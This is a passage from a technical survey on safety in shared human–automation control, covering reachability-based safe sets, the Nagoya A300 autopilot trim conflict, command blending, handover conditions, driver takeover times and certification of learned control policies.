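A slow channel also accumulates past commands. In a double integrator with a slow actuator z, dx2/dt = d + z. If the automation pushes z to the right at 0.2 per time unit, an operator who applies d = −z holds the vehicle still, and its position and speed look normal. After ten time units z has reached 2, and an operator with an authority of 3 has only 1 left for braking a movement to the right. From speed 3, the vehicle would then need 4.5 units of distance to stop instead of 1.5. Position and speed alone don't capture this difference, so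 the map of safe states must include z as a third state variable.

Disconnecting the automation does not erase that memory. According to the NTSB, the crew of an Airbus A310 approaching Moscow in February 1991 resisted their autopilot in the same way. The first violent pitch-up carried the aircraft above 1,500 feet, where the autopilot disconnected. The crew still did not know the stabiliser's position, and the aircraft pitched up twice more before they regained control. Files of the FAA, the American aviation regulator, also describe an A300 approach to Helsinki in January 1989 when the pilot accidentally engaged go-around.

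In June 1993, ten months before Nagoya, Airbus issued a software modification that let column force disconnect the autopilot in these modes above 400 feet. After the accident, the NTSB recommended that a specified force disconnect the autopilot at any height and in any mode, and that the crew get a perceptible warning whenever the stabiliser moves. It noted that Boeing and Douglas aircraft already had disconnects that worked at any altitude, and judged that either a disconnect or a warning would probably have prevented the accident. The first recommendation would replace a partial override with a complete one, and the second would show the pilots the state variable they could not see. According to FlightGlobal, the final Japanese report faulted the design of the flight-control computers as well as the crew and their training.

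### Matni and Oishi's model of the trim conflict

Matni and Oishi built their 2008 model to reproduce this conflict. Its state has four components: the angle of attack (the angle at which the air meets the wing), the pitch rate, the trimmed flight-path angle γT, and the deviation γP from that trimmed path. The actual flight-path angle is γ = γP + γT. The stabiliser acts on γT, and the elevators act on the other three components.

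The aircraft moves between seven modes. In manual mode, the pilot commands a deviation rP of up to 13.3° either way. Go-around commands a fixed climb of 6.65°, and altitude hold commands level flight. If the pilot pushes against a go-around, the aircraft enters an override mode in which the pilot controls the elevators and the autopilot controls the trim. If the pilot then selects manual, the aircraft enters a "manual out-of-trim" mode, which has the same control law as ordinary manual mode but keeps the built-up trim. The last two modes form a manoeuvre that returns the trim to zero.

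The autopilot's trim law in the override mode simplifies to

dγT/dt = −0.5° per second × sgn(γ − rT)

where rT is the autopilot's target, a climb of 10°, and sgn is +1 or −1 according to the sign of its argument. While the pilot keeps the flight path below 10°, the trim goes on rising at 0.5° per second. The pilot's success at holding the descent is therefore what keeps the stabiliser moving. Starting from zero, the trim reaches 10° after 20 seconds.

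Matni and Oishi examine what happens at that trim when the pilot selects manual. The aircraft's state counts as safe in the override mode but only marginally safe, meaning safe with a neutral pilot, in the manual out-of-trim mode. At 10° of trim, the safe set against an opposing pilot is empty, even with the 25 per cent limit on that pilot's inputs. Selecting manual therefore lowers the safety level without any change in the aircraft's motion. Part of the drop comes from how they define "safe" for the override mode. They fixed the pilot's command at −13.3°, so the label covers only the case where the pilot keeps pushing fully down.

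If the envelope's limit of 13.3° applies to the total flight-path angle, a rough calculation explains why the set is empty. A quarter of the pilot's range is 3.3°, and adding it to 10° of trim takes a steady climb to the limit, leaving no room for overshoot. With the pilot's hands off, the path settles at 10°, inside the limit. A standard go-around command of 6.65° would bring the total to 16.65°. Matni and Oishi find that this command takes the aircraft into the recoverably safe set and then out of it into a stall. The same command is routine in ordinary manual mode, where the trim is zero. The trap, according to Matni and Oishi, is that the pilot's permitted range does not shrink as the trim builds up.

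They propose using the result for a cockpit display. The overlapping sets divide the state space into cells, and each cell becomes one state of a finite diagram that shows which safety level follows from each mode the pilot might select. At 10° of trim, the diagram would show that manual flight is available but that a go-around has to wait for the trim-back manoeuvre, which takes another 20 seconds at 0.5° per second.

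The model is a weak reconstruction of the accident. Its aerodynamic data come from a Douglas DC-8, and only its mode logic follows the A300. It holds the speed near 144 knots, so it cannot represent the fall to 78 knots, and it omits engine thrust. In the model, a nose-up elevator command causes the stall, but the NTSB found the opposite elevator position in the flight data, with thrust providing the additional push. Matni and Oishi also describe the crew as aware that the aircraft was out of trim, which contradicts the Japanese commission. They claim only qualitative agreement, and the model supports the general point that a partial override can leave an aircraft in a state where an ordinary command is fatal. Determining when the real aircraft crossed each boundary would require an A300 model that includes changes in speed and thrust.

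### Blending two safe commands

Two safe commands can have an unsafe average, so blending can cause a collision even though it appears gentler because neither side ever loses a control surface. Suppose Mitchell's drifting point is on the centre line at horizontal position 2, three time units from the smaller obstacle, which begins at 5 and extends 2 units above and below the line. The operator steers fully up, which alone would carry the point over the obstacle at a height of 3, while the automation steers fully down, which alone would carry it under at a height of −3. A blend with weight λ on the operator reaches a height of 3(2λ − 1), so the point hits the obstacle for every λ between 1/6 and 5/6.

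Two safe commands can blend into an unsafe one where the value function V has a crease. Here V = |y| + 3 − s is the margin by which the point can still pass, where s is its horizontal position and y is its height. Above the centre line, V changes at the rate v − 1, where v is the vertical speed. This rate is linear in v, so if two commands each keep V from falling, every average of them does too. The same is true of any system whose dynamics F are linear in the applied input v, wherever V has a gradient. On the centre line, V has a crease and changes at the rate |v| − 1. At s = 3 on this line, V is zero and the only acceptable commands are fully up and fully down. Every mixture of the two leads into the unsafe set, so certifying each source separately does not certify the blend.

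The remedy is to check the command after the blend. Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions*, do this for a robot arm that a person steers in virtual reality. Their system averages the person's target pose with the automation's, and gives the automation less weight the further the two are apart. A solver then looks for joint angles that follow the blended pose, subject to the constraint

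∇h · Δθ + γh + βh³ ≥ 0

Here h is the distance to the nearest obstacle minus a safety margin, Δθ is the next change in the joint angles, and γ and β are positive constants. The closer the arm is to the obstacle, the more slowly it may approach.

In simulated runs through a shelf with narrow openings, the arm made 44 collisions per run without obstacle avoidance, 19 when the solver penalised closeness, and 17 with the hard constraint. Among moving obstacles the figures were 13.4, 1.6 and 2.1, so the constraint did not reduce the number of collisions below that with the penalty, though it made them shorter and shallower. Some contact remained because the solver works in discrete steps and uses a local linear approximation. The constraint also covers only one step ahead and does not account for the speed of obstacles. It is correctly placed after the blend, but it does not amount to a reachability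 certificate.

Ten people then used the system to put three cubes into a basket amid clutter. Blending without the constraint tended to increase collisions compared with unassisted control. Adding the constraint reduced them, but collisions were fewest with the constraint alone. Participants tended to prefer either no assistance or blending with the constraint. The group was too small to establish these differences, and Guler and colleagues present them as trends.

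Some assistance systems treat the operator's input as evidence of what the operator wants, rather than averaging it with the controller's command. Aronson and Short (2024), in *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems*, analyse such a system as dynamics that the user has to control. The assistance keeps a score for each possible goal, raises the scores of the goals that fit the user's latest input, and takes the action with the best expected value. The scores accumulate without limit, so after 20 steps towards one goal, a user who changes course needs about 20 equally strong steps the other way to level the scores. Aronson and Short suggest multiplying the old scores by a factor below 1 at every step. With a factor of 0.9, levelling the scores takes six steps.

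They also show that the user cannot produce some actions with any input. In open space, the assistance drives the robot towards the region spanned by its list of goals, and once the robot is inside, the user cannot get it out. The operator's real authority can therefore be much smaller than the joystick's range. If an obstacle appears and the only escape leads away from every listed goal, even an operator who assists perfectly cannot take it. A safety analysis that maximises over the whole joystick range would wrongly classify that state as recoverable.

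A blend can also serve as a passage to complete override. Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models on the bridge*, use one on a five-metre research ferry whose operator sits ashore. When the ferry meets something unfamiliar, such as a diver's flag, a vision-language model (a network that interprets images and text) picks one of up to 15 short paths over open water, or tells the ferry to hold its position. The ferry follows the chosen path at 1 knot until the operator takes over with a joystick. The applied thrust is

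v = (1 − ρ)u + (0.5 + 0.5ρ)d

While the operator moves the joystick, ρ rises from 0 to 1 over a fixed transition time. The operator's command takes effect at half strength immediately and reaches full strength at the end of the transition, when the automation's weight has fallen to zero.

For the double integrator, with 3 on each side, this rule leaves a net braking of 1.5 − 4.5ρ against an opposing operator. The safety guarantee covers 72 per cent of the constraint set when the operator first touches the joystick, but none of it once ρ reaches 1/3, a third of the way through the transition to full operator authority. The designers wanted immediate human control, but no rule that gives the operator such control can also guarantee safety against that operator.

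In a sea trial, five people took over the ferry after it had begun to avoid a diver's flag, and all five docked it safely. Several of them did not fully understand whether the automation was acting or only suggesting an action. The Nagoya crew had a similar difficulty, but their speed left them far less time to resolve it.

### Complete override and the conditions for handing back

Let π be a learned policy and S the set of states certified for it. The certificate says that if the state starts in S and v = π(x) at every moment, then the state stays in the constraint set. During a complete override v = d, so this condition may not hold. When it doesn't, the certificate is still true but gives no information about where the vehicle will go. The vehicle is safe if the operator happens to choose the same inputs as the policy would, but the certificate doesn't ensure that they will.

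A guarantee for a limited time is still possible. Let V_S be a function that is at least zero exactly on S, and let the operator do anything at all for a time T. The relevant value function is

V(x, T) = min over input signals d of [ min over 0 ≤ τ ≤ T of V_S(x(τ)) ]

This is the calculation from the beginning, except that V_S replaces the margin l and the automation has no input to maximise over. If V(x, T) ≥ 0, the operator can do anything for a time T, and the policy can still take over safely at any moment in that time.

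Suppose the double integrator is at rest in mid-track and the operator accelerates at the full 3. After time t it is at position 1.5t² with speed 3t. A policy that brakes at 3 can still stop it if 1.5t² ≤ 5 − 1.5t², which allows an override of up to 1.29 time units. If the policy never brakes harder than 2, the limit drops to 1.15. At 1.29 the vehicle is at position 2.5 with speed 3.87. Full braking would stop it in exactly the 2.5 units of track that remain, but the weaker policy would need 3.75. The state is in the largest safe set but outside the set certified for the weaker policy, so a handback test has to use the policy's own set.

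How control returns also matters. On Christensen and colleagues' ferry, the automation's weight begins to rise again once the joystick has been still for the transition time. The same rule returns control to the automation if the radio link fails. The rule depends on joystick input and elapsed time, not on the vessel's state. This is a reasonable simplification for a ferry at 1 knot that can hold its position, but it could be dangerous for a faster vehicle. If braking on the double integrator increases linearly from 0 to 3 over one time unit, stopping from speed 3 takes 2.9 units of track, compared with 1.5 if full braking is available at once. The certified set for a gradual handback is therefore smaller than the set for an immediate one and needs its own computation.

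The same condition appears wherever one controller takes over from another. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, study a robot that discovers obstacles as it moves, so its safety filter has to change. Each filter has a domain, the set of states from which it can guarantee safety. A new filter takes over only when its domain contains the robot's current state. Until then the old filter stays in force. It treats everything beyond sensor range as unsafe, so the robot always has a safe action left. The robot never violated the safety requirement in their experiments, as expected of a method that guarantees this by construction.

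This solution is harder to apply with a human operator. An old filter can keep running until its successor is ready, but if an operator lets go of the controls outside S, refusing the handback would leave nobody in control of the vehicle. A separate backup controller with a larger certified set could first bring the vehicle back into S, or a filter could keep the operator from leaving S at all. Corsi and colleagues define their filter to work with any unverified controller, and a person can take that controller's place. The filter passes allowed inputs through unchanged and replaces any other input with an allowed one. Because it determines every input applied to the vehicle, the certificate applies to the filter and stays valid throughout the override. However, the operator can no longer perform maneuvers that the model wrongly rules out, such as swerving across a line that the constraint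 set represents as a wall.

Handover from the automation to the pilot needs its own test, because a state that is acceptable for the side giving up control may not be acceptable for the side receiving it. In Matni and Oishi's model, at the 10° of trim reached at Nagoya, the aircraft handed to the pilot is safe only if the pilot does not move the elevators.

### When the override itself may fail

All these rules assume that an override takes effect when the operator asks for it. *Flip-Team* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) drops that assumption. In its model, either the human or the automation has complete control at each time step. The automation can hand over control by agreement at any time, but can take it only if the human agrees. If the human tries to override without the automation's agreement, the attempt succeeds with probability p, which represents delays and arbitration in the interface.

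Both sides minimise the same expected cost, which includes a price h for the human's switching action and a price a for the automation's. Let Δ be the future cost that human control would save. An override attempt costs h and saves pΔ on average, so it beats doing nothing when Δ ≥ h/p. An agreed handover costs h + a and saves all of Δ, so the override attempt is the better of the two only when Δ ≤ a/(1 − p). Both conditions can hold only if

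p ≥ h/(h + a)

In a one-dimensional example with h = 0.35 and a = 0.2, this threshold is 0.636. Override attempts first became worthwhile at a success probability of about 0.68, and at 0.9 they were the best choice in 32 of 40 time steps. With a less reliable interface, arranging the handover is better than trying to force it.

The published theorem omits the comparison between doing nothing and an agreed handover. The handover is better only when Δ exceeds h + a. In the same example with p = 0.4, the published rule triggers a handover as soon as Δ exceeds 0.33, even though h + a is 0.55.

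Banik and Hovakimyan also simulate a car keeping its lane at 15 metres per second for three seconds. Two fixed steering formulas represent the human and the automation, and the human's is more aggressive. Optimal switching lowers the bound on the cost by 18.65 per cent compared with leaving the automation in charge throughout. Leaving the human in charge throughout lowers it by 17.64 per cent, so switching adds only about one percentage point. All transfers of control in the example are by agreement and none are forced overrides, because p is set to 0.6, below the threshold of 0.667 given by the example's costs.

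The model has no constraint set. Leaving the lane is a cost to be weighed against other costs, so a controller with a low expected cost may still crash occasionally. A worst-case safe set cannot use p either, because any value below 1 allows an unbroken run of failures, and the guarantee therefore cannot count on the operator's help. A probabilistic guarantee is possible if there is a deadline. If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.6 and there are ten attempts a second, the chance that all five attempts in half a second fail is 0.4⁵, about 1 per cent. This requires the attempts to fail independently, and a jammed switch would make all five fail. The figure also covers only the attempts that the operator makes, and in the model the operator always decides to intervene at the best possible moment.

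## When a certificate may count on the operator

A vehicle that is recoverably safe but no longer marginally safe needs the operator's help. Relying on such a state means assuming that the operator knows which input is needed, applies it in time and stays within the bounds used in the calculation. A reachability calculation can determine what help is needed and how soon, but only evidence about people can show whether they will give it. The weaker assumption that the operator will not oppose the automation needs similar evidence, because people can respect a limit only if they know about it, as the Nagoya accident showed.

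### What the operator has to know

A cockpit display leaves out most of what an autopilot is doing, and pilots choose their next action based on what it shows. *Hybrid Verification of an Interface for an Automatic Landing* (Oishi, Mitchell and colleagues, 2002) checks whether a display gives a pilot enough information to safely land a large jet or break off the landing. In the model, the automation enforces the safe set within each mode, so the aircraft can become unsafe only when the pilot switches modes, since nobody can guarantee what the pilot will do. The check runs two finite-state machines side by side, one for the display and one derived from the safe sets. The display fails if it classes an unsafe mode as safe, omits a mode change that the aircraft can make, or announces one that cannot happen.

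*Invariance-Preserving Abstractions of Hybrid Systems* (Oishi, Mitchell and colleagues, 2008) turns this into a general procedure for designing displays. The designer splits the system at every switch the human controls, leaving pieces that run automatically, then computes a safe set for each piece. The cells formed by the overlapping sets become the states of a finite machine, as in the cockpit display for the trim conflict. Standard techniques then merge the states that the operator doesn't need to tell apart.

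Oishi and colleagues give the example of a driver who sees a traffic light turn yellow. The light stays yellow for 4 seconds, the intersection is 10 metres long, and the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. The car can brake at 4 m/s², accelerate at 2 m/s² and travel at up to 24 m/s. At top speed it needs 108 metres to stop, including the reaction time, but it can clear the intersection before the light turns red only if it is within 86 metres. Between those distances the driver cannot avoid running the red light. At 12 m/s the car needs 36 metres to stop and can clear the intersection from up to 44 metres away, so either choice works between those distances. The display therefore has to distinguish states where only braking works, only accelerating works, both work or neither does. Oishi and colleagues reduce their machine to five messages: continue driving, slow to stop, accelerate, accelerate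 or brake, and unsafe.

For the landing jet, the machine has 111 states before reduction. The calculation finds states from which the aircraft can land safely but cannot safely break off the landing. In the 2002 model, the pilot changes the flap setting at the start of the climb. The calculation also shows that if the pilot may first let the aircraft gain speed, a safe climb is possible from a considerably larger region. Oishi and colleagues report that the method correctly predicted problematic interactions in a commercial flight simulator.

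That procedure covers only switches, whereas a pilot also moves the controls continuously. Matni and Oishi extended it to continuous inputs by using their nested sets as the cells. For the double integrator, the display has four states in order: safe, marginally safe, recoverably safe and unsafe. Because the sets are nested, the vehicle can move only between neighbouring states. Matni and Oishi call a display *safety-informative* if each of its states has a single safety level and it shows whether the operator's help is optional or required.

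A display with only these four states would still leave the operator to work out the direction and size of the input needed. The recoverably safe state includes vehicles heading for the right-hand limit and vehicles heading for the left-hand one, which need opposite inputs. The required input also ranges from almost nothing to the full 3. Computing more sets would divide that range into steps, and Matni and Oishi suggest matching the steps to increasingly urgent alerts. The operator would have to work out the direction from the speed, so the display must show the speed too.

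*Trust-Based User-Interface Design for Human-Automation Systems* (Vinod, Thorpe and colleagues, 2020) examines which quantities a display needs. It counts operators as aware of the situation if they can reconstruct the quantities that matter for the task and predict how those quantities will change. Its *user information index* is the number of independent state variables that someone can work out from the displayed quantities and their rates of change. A display is sufficient if adding the quantities that matter for the task would not raise the index.

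In their example, a robot on a line has to stay above a minimum speed. The operator can ensure this with a display of position, by watching how fast it changes, but not with a display of acceleration, which they would have to add up over time from an unknown starting speed. By the same criterion, an operator of the double integrator can manage with position alone but not with speed alone, because speed doesn't show the distance to the limit.

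Vinod and colleagues also require a higher index when the operator trusts the automation less, reasoning that a distrustful operator wants to keep track of more. They leave excessive trust for later work. This is a serious omission for a certificate that relies on the operator's help, since an operator who trusts the automation too much may not be ready to give it. Both lines of work also assume that people take in what the display shows. Oishi and colleagues state that the user "can and does process all information displayed". Under that assumption, the calculation can show that a display is inadequate but not that an operator will understand an adequate one.

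### How soon help must arrive

The recoverably safe set is based on the assumption that the operator helps immediately. Matni and Oishi do not calculate how long that help can be delayed in a given state, so the figures here come from a separate calculation on their example, which assumes its units are metres and seconds.

The vehicle is at position 4 with speed 3, one metre from the limit. The automation brakes at 3 m/s² from the start, and the operator adds another 3 after a delay of t seconds. During the delay the vehicle covers 3t − 1.5t² metres and slows to 3 − 3t. Full joint braking then stops it in a further (3 − 3t)²/12 metres, so the total distance is

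0.75 + 1.5t − 0.75t²

This must not exceed 1 metre, so t can be at most 1 − √(2/3), or about 0.18 seconds. An operator who is still pressing the accelerator fully has only 0.08 seconds to switch to full braking, because until then the two inputs cancel and the vehicle keeps its speed.

Drivers take far longer than that. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on how people take over from a car that drives itself under some conditions. It defines takeover time as the interval from the car's request to the driver's first conscious input, usually when the steering wheel has turned by more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal has moved by more than 10 per cent. An analysis of 520 cases from the literature found study means between 0.69 and 19.79 seconds, with an average of 2.72. In records of 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers,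 the average was 1.14 seconds.

These drivers had handed over the whole driving task, and many were reading, on the phone or watching a video. An operator already at the controls could well be faster. But even the shortest mean time in the studies is nearly four times the time available, and it covers only the time until the driver begins an input, while the calculation requires full braking. The attentive driver in the yellow-light example gets 1.5 seconds.

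A designer can build the delay into the set. The calculation first finds the value function for an assisting operator. It then uses that function in place of the margin l and runs the neutral equation for the length of the delay T. For the double integrator moving right at speed v, the distance needed becomes

v²/12 + vT/2 − 0.75T² if v > 3T, and v²/6 otherwise

In the second case, the stopping distance is the neutral one, because the automation has already stopped the vehicle when help arrives. A delay of 0.69 seconds reduces the recoverably safe share of the constraint set from 93.1 per cent to 87.5 per cent. A delay of 1.14 seconds reduces it to 86.3 per cent, barely above the marginally safe share of 86.1 per cent. If the delay is 1.67 seconds or longer, the operator adds nothing, because the automation alone can stop the vehicle from any permitted speed in that time. In this example,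 a realistic delay removes almost all the gain from assuming that the operator assists. A slower system, such as a ship, would keep more of that gain.

The delay also limits the usefulness of the four-state display. In the earlier run with the accelerator held down at speed 3, the display would show "recoverably safe" for only a quarter of a second before "unsafe". Matni and Oishi describe the recoverably safe states as a buffer in which the operator can correct a mistake, but that is too short for any driver to use. For the automation to stop the vehicle alone, an operator who needs 1.14 seconds to release the accelerator must get the warning at position 0.08, and one who needs 2.72 seconds must get it at −4.66, almost at the other end of the track.

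Average takeover times are also the wrong basis for a guarantee. Liang and colleagues found that takeover times are typically skewed, with some drivers needing far longer than the mean. The warning times recommended in the experiments they list range from 5 to 15 seconds, and the usual figure of 7 seconds, in which a car at 120 km/h covers 233 metres, may be too short for most drivers in real conditions. In these studies the recommended warning time exceeded the takeover time by 6 seconds on average, which gives the driver time to understand the situation and manoeuvre. If warnings come even earlier, drivers may take them for false alarms and ignore them. Liang and colleagues therefore propose predicting each driver's takeover time and adding a buffer, though they acknowledge that both the prediction and the buffer need more research.

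### Worst-case bounds and models of other drivers

Even a well-informed, quick operator may do something the calculation has ruled out. Most research on this problem concerns other road users, who control separate vehicles, so the results do not apply directly to an operator who shares the controls.

*On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Probabilistic Planning Frameworks* (Leung, Schmerling and colleagues, 2018) offers good evidence for worst-case bounds. In its experiments, a full-size automated car had to swap lanes with a human-driven car that started beside it. For safety, the human steered either a virtual car by joystick or a one-tenth-scale model by radio control. A planner predicted the human's behaviour, but whenever the value function came close to zero, the controller underneath ignored the prediction and accepted only inputs that would keep the value from falling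 whatever the other driver did. The prediction could therefore be wrong without making the car unsafe, and the car avoided collisions even when the other one swerved at it carelessly or deliberately. A controller that switched to the single best escape manoeuvre also reacted to the threat, but it took the car far outside its lane.

Worst-case bounds work here because each driver has a separate vehicle, so another driver can steer towards the automated car but cannot cancel its brakes. Leung and colleagues gave both cars the same steady-state limits on power, steering and friction, and the calculation still produced a useful safe set. In the shared double integrator, by contrast, equal authority leaves a safe set with no area.

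The objection to worst-case bounds is that they make a car intervene in ordinary traffic. *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) keeps the adversarial calculation but narrows the range of inputs the adversary can use. It models the other driver as either a leader, who expects the automated car to give way, or a follower, who gives way to the automated car. A second unknown, β, measures how closely the driver fits the model. The car updates its belief about both from the driver's recent behaviour and discards any future trajectory whose probability is below 0.001. The highest and lowest inputs in the remaining trajectories become the driver's bounds in the Hamiltonian. When a driver behaves unexpectedly, the belief shifts to low values of β, under which almost any trajectory is plausible, and the bounds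 widen towards the full physical range.

Tian and colleagues simulated merging at a roundabout, with 20 interactions for each of three kinds of driver. With a driver who fitted the model, the override rate, a measure of how often the safety controller took over, fell from 23.3 under worst-case bounds to 4.7. With a noisier driver it fell from 29.8 to 7.3. As intended, it hardly changed with a distracted driver who ignored the other car, going from 42.1 to 41.7. There were no collisions with either method. When the researchers removed β, so that the car always relied on its model, it collided with the distracted driver in 25 per cent of the interactions. The car therefore needed a way to rely less on the model when the driver did not fit it. However, the tests were small, and 20 runs without a collision cannot rule out a collision rate of about 14 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level.

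They also replayed 200 interactions from recorded traffic, with one of the two human drivers standing in for the automated car. These drivers entered the worst-case unsafe set more often than the smaller set from the new method. But they sometimes entered even the smallest set the method could produce, which was computed with hindsight from the inputs the other driver later used. This is probably because the calculation allows the other driver to apply the most extreme of those inputs at any moment. Normal drivers accept states that the calculation classes as unsafe, which explains why a car that uses worst-case bounds is so hesitant.

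Falling back on worst-case bounds can come too late, because the car may already be in a state that the wider bounds class as unsafe. *Belief-space* filters address this by making the car's belief part of the state, so that the value function accounts for whether the car will learn enough in time to respond. In an example from *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026), a car meets someone crossing the road who may be a pedestrian or a Segway rider. The pedestrian's velocity along one axis lies between −2 and 2 m/s, and the rider's between −8 and 0. While both remain plausible, the filter guards against every velocity from −8 to 2. Once the probability of a rider falls below 0.2, it guards only against −2 to 2.

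If the person is a rider after all, the filter has discarded the dangerous speeds. Hu's simulated opponent also learned to exploit the inference by keeping the car's belief almost evenly split, so that the car could not identify the person in time. Hu therefore tests the filter on sampled starting states, concentrating on regions where the inference should be reliable. This certifies a larger safe set than a test that ignores the quality of the inference, but the guarantee holds only with high probability. Wang and colleagues report that belief-space filters have also been less conservative in driving scenarios from Waymo's traffic recordings.

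*Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026) replaces the worst case with a probability distribution over human actions and guarantees safety at a chosen confidence level. The safety margin grows when predictions become uncertain. In a simulated crowd, the robot met this guarantee, while a standard filter behaved unsafely. An unlikely human action can still cause a collision, so the guarantee does not replace a safe set that holds for every input within the bounds.

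### Models of the person at the same controls

Oh and colleagues observed in 2025 that similar methods for shared control "remain scarce". *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams* (McPherson, Scobee and colleagues, 2018) comes close to such a method. It assumes that a supervisor has a mental safe set, based on a possibly mistaken idea of how the robot moves, and intervenes when the robot reaches the edge of that set.

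Twelve people steered a simulated vehicle for a minute to learn how it handled. They then watched it drive towards obstacles and marked the point at which they would intervene. The researchers used these points to estimate how sharply each person believed the vehicle could turn, by picking the best fit from a library of precomputed value functions. In 397 of the 440 interventions, the vehicle could still have avoided the obstacle by itself.

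In the last phase, each participant supervised teams of robots that detected an obstacle 80 per cent of the time. The supervisor had to infer from the robots' motion which obstacles they had missed and remove them. Robots that turned away only at the edge of the true safe set led to 12.54 unnecessary interventions per trial. Robots that turned at the edge of an estimate of the supervisor's own safe set led to 7.31, a statistically significant reduction, because a robot that crossed the supervisor's boundary had probably missed the obstacle. But robots that treated every obstacle as twice its size led to only 4.68, which was not significantly different from 7.31. Trust did not improve significantly, and participants showed no clear preference for the personal estimate over the larger buffer.

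McPherson and colleagues assumed that supervisors intervene early enough, and they excluded anyone whose estimated set did not fit that assumption. Their results, which cover 11 people, show that cautious supervisors intervene too often. For a certificate that counts on the supervisor, the exclusion is the most important feature of the study, because it means the results cannot show how many supervisors would intervene too late.

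A model of an operator's behaviour could enter the reachability calculation as a narrower range of inputs, as Tian and colleagues' model of another driver does. Suppose there were evidence that the double integrator's operator always brakes with at least 1.5 when the vehicle is moving right towards danger. Even the worst input in that range would help, and the guaranteed net braking would be 4.5, just enough to save the vehicle at position 4 and speed 3. The calculation would still treat the operator as an opponent, but the certificate would depend on the operator's help. It would also depend on that help starting at the first instant, which the takeover data rule out.

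A mistaken range is more dangerous when the operator shares the controls. Suppose the automation has learned to assume that the operator never opposes it with more than 1, and the vehicle is at position 2.75 with speed 3. It needs 2.25 metres to stop, which is exactly the distance left before the limit. If the operator now opposes the automation with 2, the net braking falls to 1 and the vehicle reaches the limit at a speed of 2.1. Widening the assumed range at that point correctly reclassifies the state as unsafe but does not make it safe. The automation can rely on the narrow range only while the vehicle is also in the safe set for the wider one, or while it can still get back there. Corsi and colleagues place this condition on a change of filter.

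Another problem with learning about an operator from shared driving is that the automation influences the behaviour it measures. Uzun and Yildiz describe how this creates a loop in systems that adjust assistance to the pilot's workload. Faulty assistance disturbs the aircraft, the pilot's inputs change in response, and the system reacts to the changed inputs by allowing more of the same assistance. Their filter avoids the loop by basing its limits on a prediction of how the pilot would act without assistance. A simple formula predicts the pilot's command from the difference between the desired and actual pitch, with one time constant for anticipation and another for muscular delay. A further constraint keeps the real aircraft close to the predicted one. The limits are only as accurate as the formula, which requires knowing the pilot's desired pitch.

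Other shared-control designs try not to depend on the operator's help. In *Safety-Critical Human-Machine Shared Driving for Vehicle Collision Avoidance based on Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* (2025), a real driver swerved around obstacles in a test car that blended the driver's steering with the machine's. When the driver steered poorly, the baseline car scraped an obstacle, while the car with shared control avoided contact and travelled 4.5 metres further in the same six seconds. One manoeuvre is slim evidence, but it tests the important case, in which the driver's input is inadequate. Oh and colleagues likewise do not explicitly model the driver's intentions in their filter, so it does not rely on predicting the driver correctly.

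## A learned controller as a fixed part of the system

The earlier calculations have the automation apply the best available input at every state, regardless of what is assumed about the operator, so they show only whether some controller could keep the system safe. An engineer who has already trained a policy π needs to know whether π itself keeps the system safe.

To find out, the engineer substitutes π(x) for u in the dynamics. The policy is then a fixed part of the system, like the vehicle's mass, and only the operator's input remains free:

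opposing: H_π = min over d in αD of ∇V · f(x, π(x), d)

neutral: H_π = ∇V · f(x, π(x), 0)

assisting: H_π = max over d in αD of ∇V · f(x, π(x), d)

Because π(x) is only one of the inputs in U, none of these Hamiltonians can exceed the corresponding one with the maximum over u. By Platzer's comparison result, the policy's value function V_π is therefore nowhere higher than V, so the policy's safe set lies inside the best controller's. Isaacs' condition is also no longer needed, because at most one side still has a choice and the order of moves doesn't matter.

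With a neutral operator neither side has one, so each state has exactly one future. Vats, Xia and Figueroa (2026), in *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies*, show that V_π is then the smallest margin along that one trajectory, which a simulation can find without a grid or a differential equation. They study policies that a robot learns from human demonstrations and that guide it to a target. The simulation can stop once the robot is certain to stay within a small safe region around the target. If the policy approaches the target at an exponential rate κ, this happens by the time

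T = (2/κ) ln(cr/η)

where r is the starting distance, η is the radius of the safe region and c is a constant from the proof of stability. Vats and colleagues prove that the states with V_π ≥ 0 form the largest part of the constraint set that the robot never leaves under the policy alone. The calculation has no place for an operator's input, however, and one simulation covers only one starting state.

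### A policy that brakes too gently

In Matni and Oishi's double integrator, the automation can brake at up to 3. Suppose a learned policy brakes at only 1.5 whenever the vehicle is moving and does nothing when it is at rest. This policy is hypothetical, and the figures below come from applying the stopping-distance rule to it.

| Operator | Share of the constraint set that some controller could keep safe | Share that this policy keeps safe |
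|---|---|---|
| Opposing, up to 2 | 60% | 0% |
| Opposing, up to 1 | 79% | 42% |
| Neutral | 86% | 72% |
| Assisting, up to 3 | 93% | 91% |

If the operator's input is limited to 2, the policy's safe set is empty. The operator can push 0.5 harder than the policy, enough to force even a vehicle at rest in mid-track past the limit in about 4.5 time units. The existence calculation still gives 60 per cent because it assumes the automation can use braking that the policy never uses. If the operator is fully helpful, most of the policy's weakness does not show.

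The two value functions can have opposite signs at the same state. At position 2 with speed 3.5 and a neutral operator, V is 0.96 and V_π is −1.08, so the vehicle crosses the limit although its brakes could have stopped it in time.

### Following sets of states through a network

A grid can store V_π as easily as V, but it still becomes impractical beyond about six dimensions. Fixing the policy opens another route. Forward calculations are unreliable only when someone can choose an input to keep the system safe, and the automation no longer has that choice. Most tools for neural controllers therefore move a whole set of states forward in time:

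1. Choose a box of starting states.
2. Bound the policy's output over every state in the box.
3. Bound the states that the dynamics can produce during one control period, for every output within those bounds and every permitted operator input.
4. Check these states against the constraint set, and use the set for the end of the period as the next starting set.

A network small enough to work through by hand shows what happens in the second step. Let ReLU(z) equal z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, as in the most common kind of artificial neuron. For a vehicle moving right, let the braking be

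b = ReLU(x2) − ReLU(x2 − 1.5)

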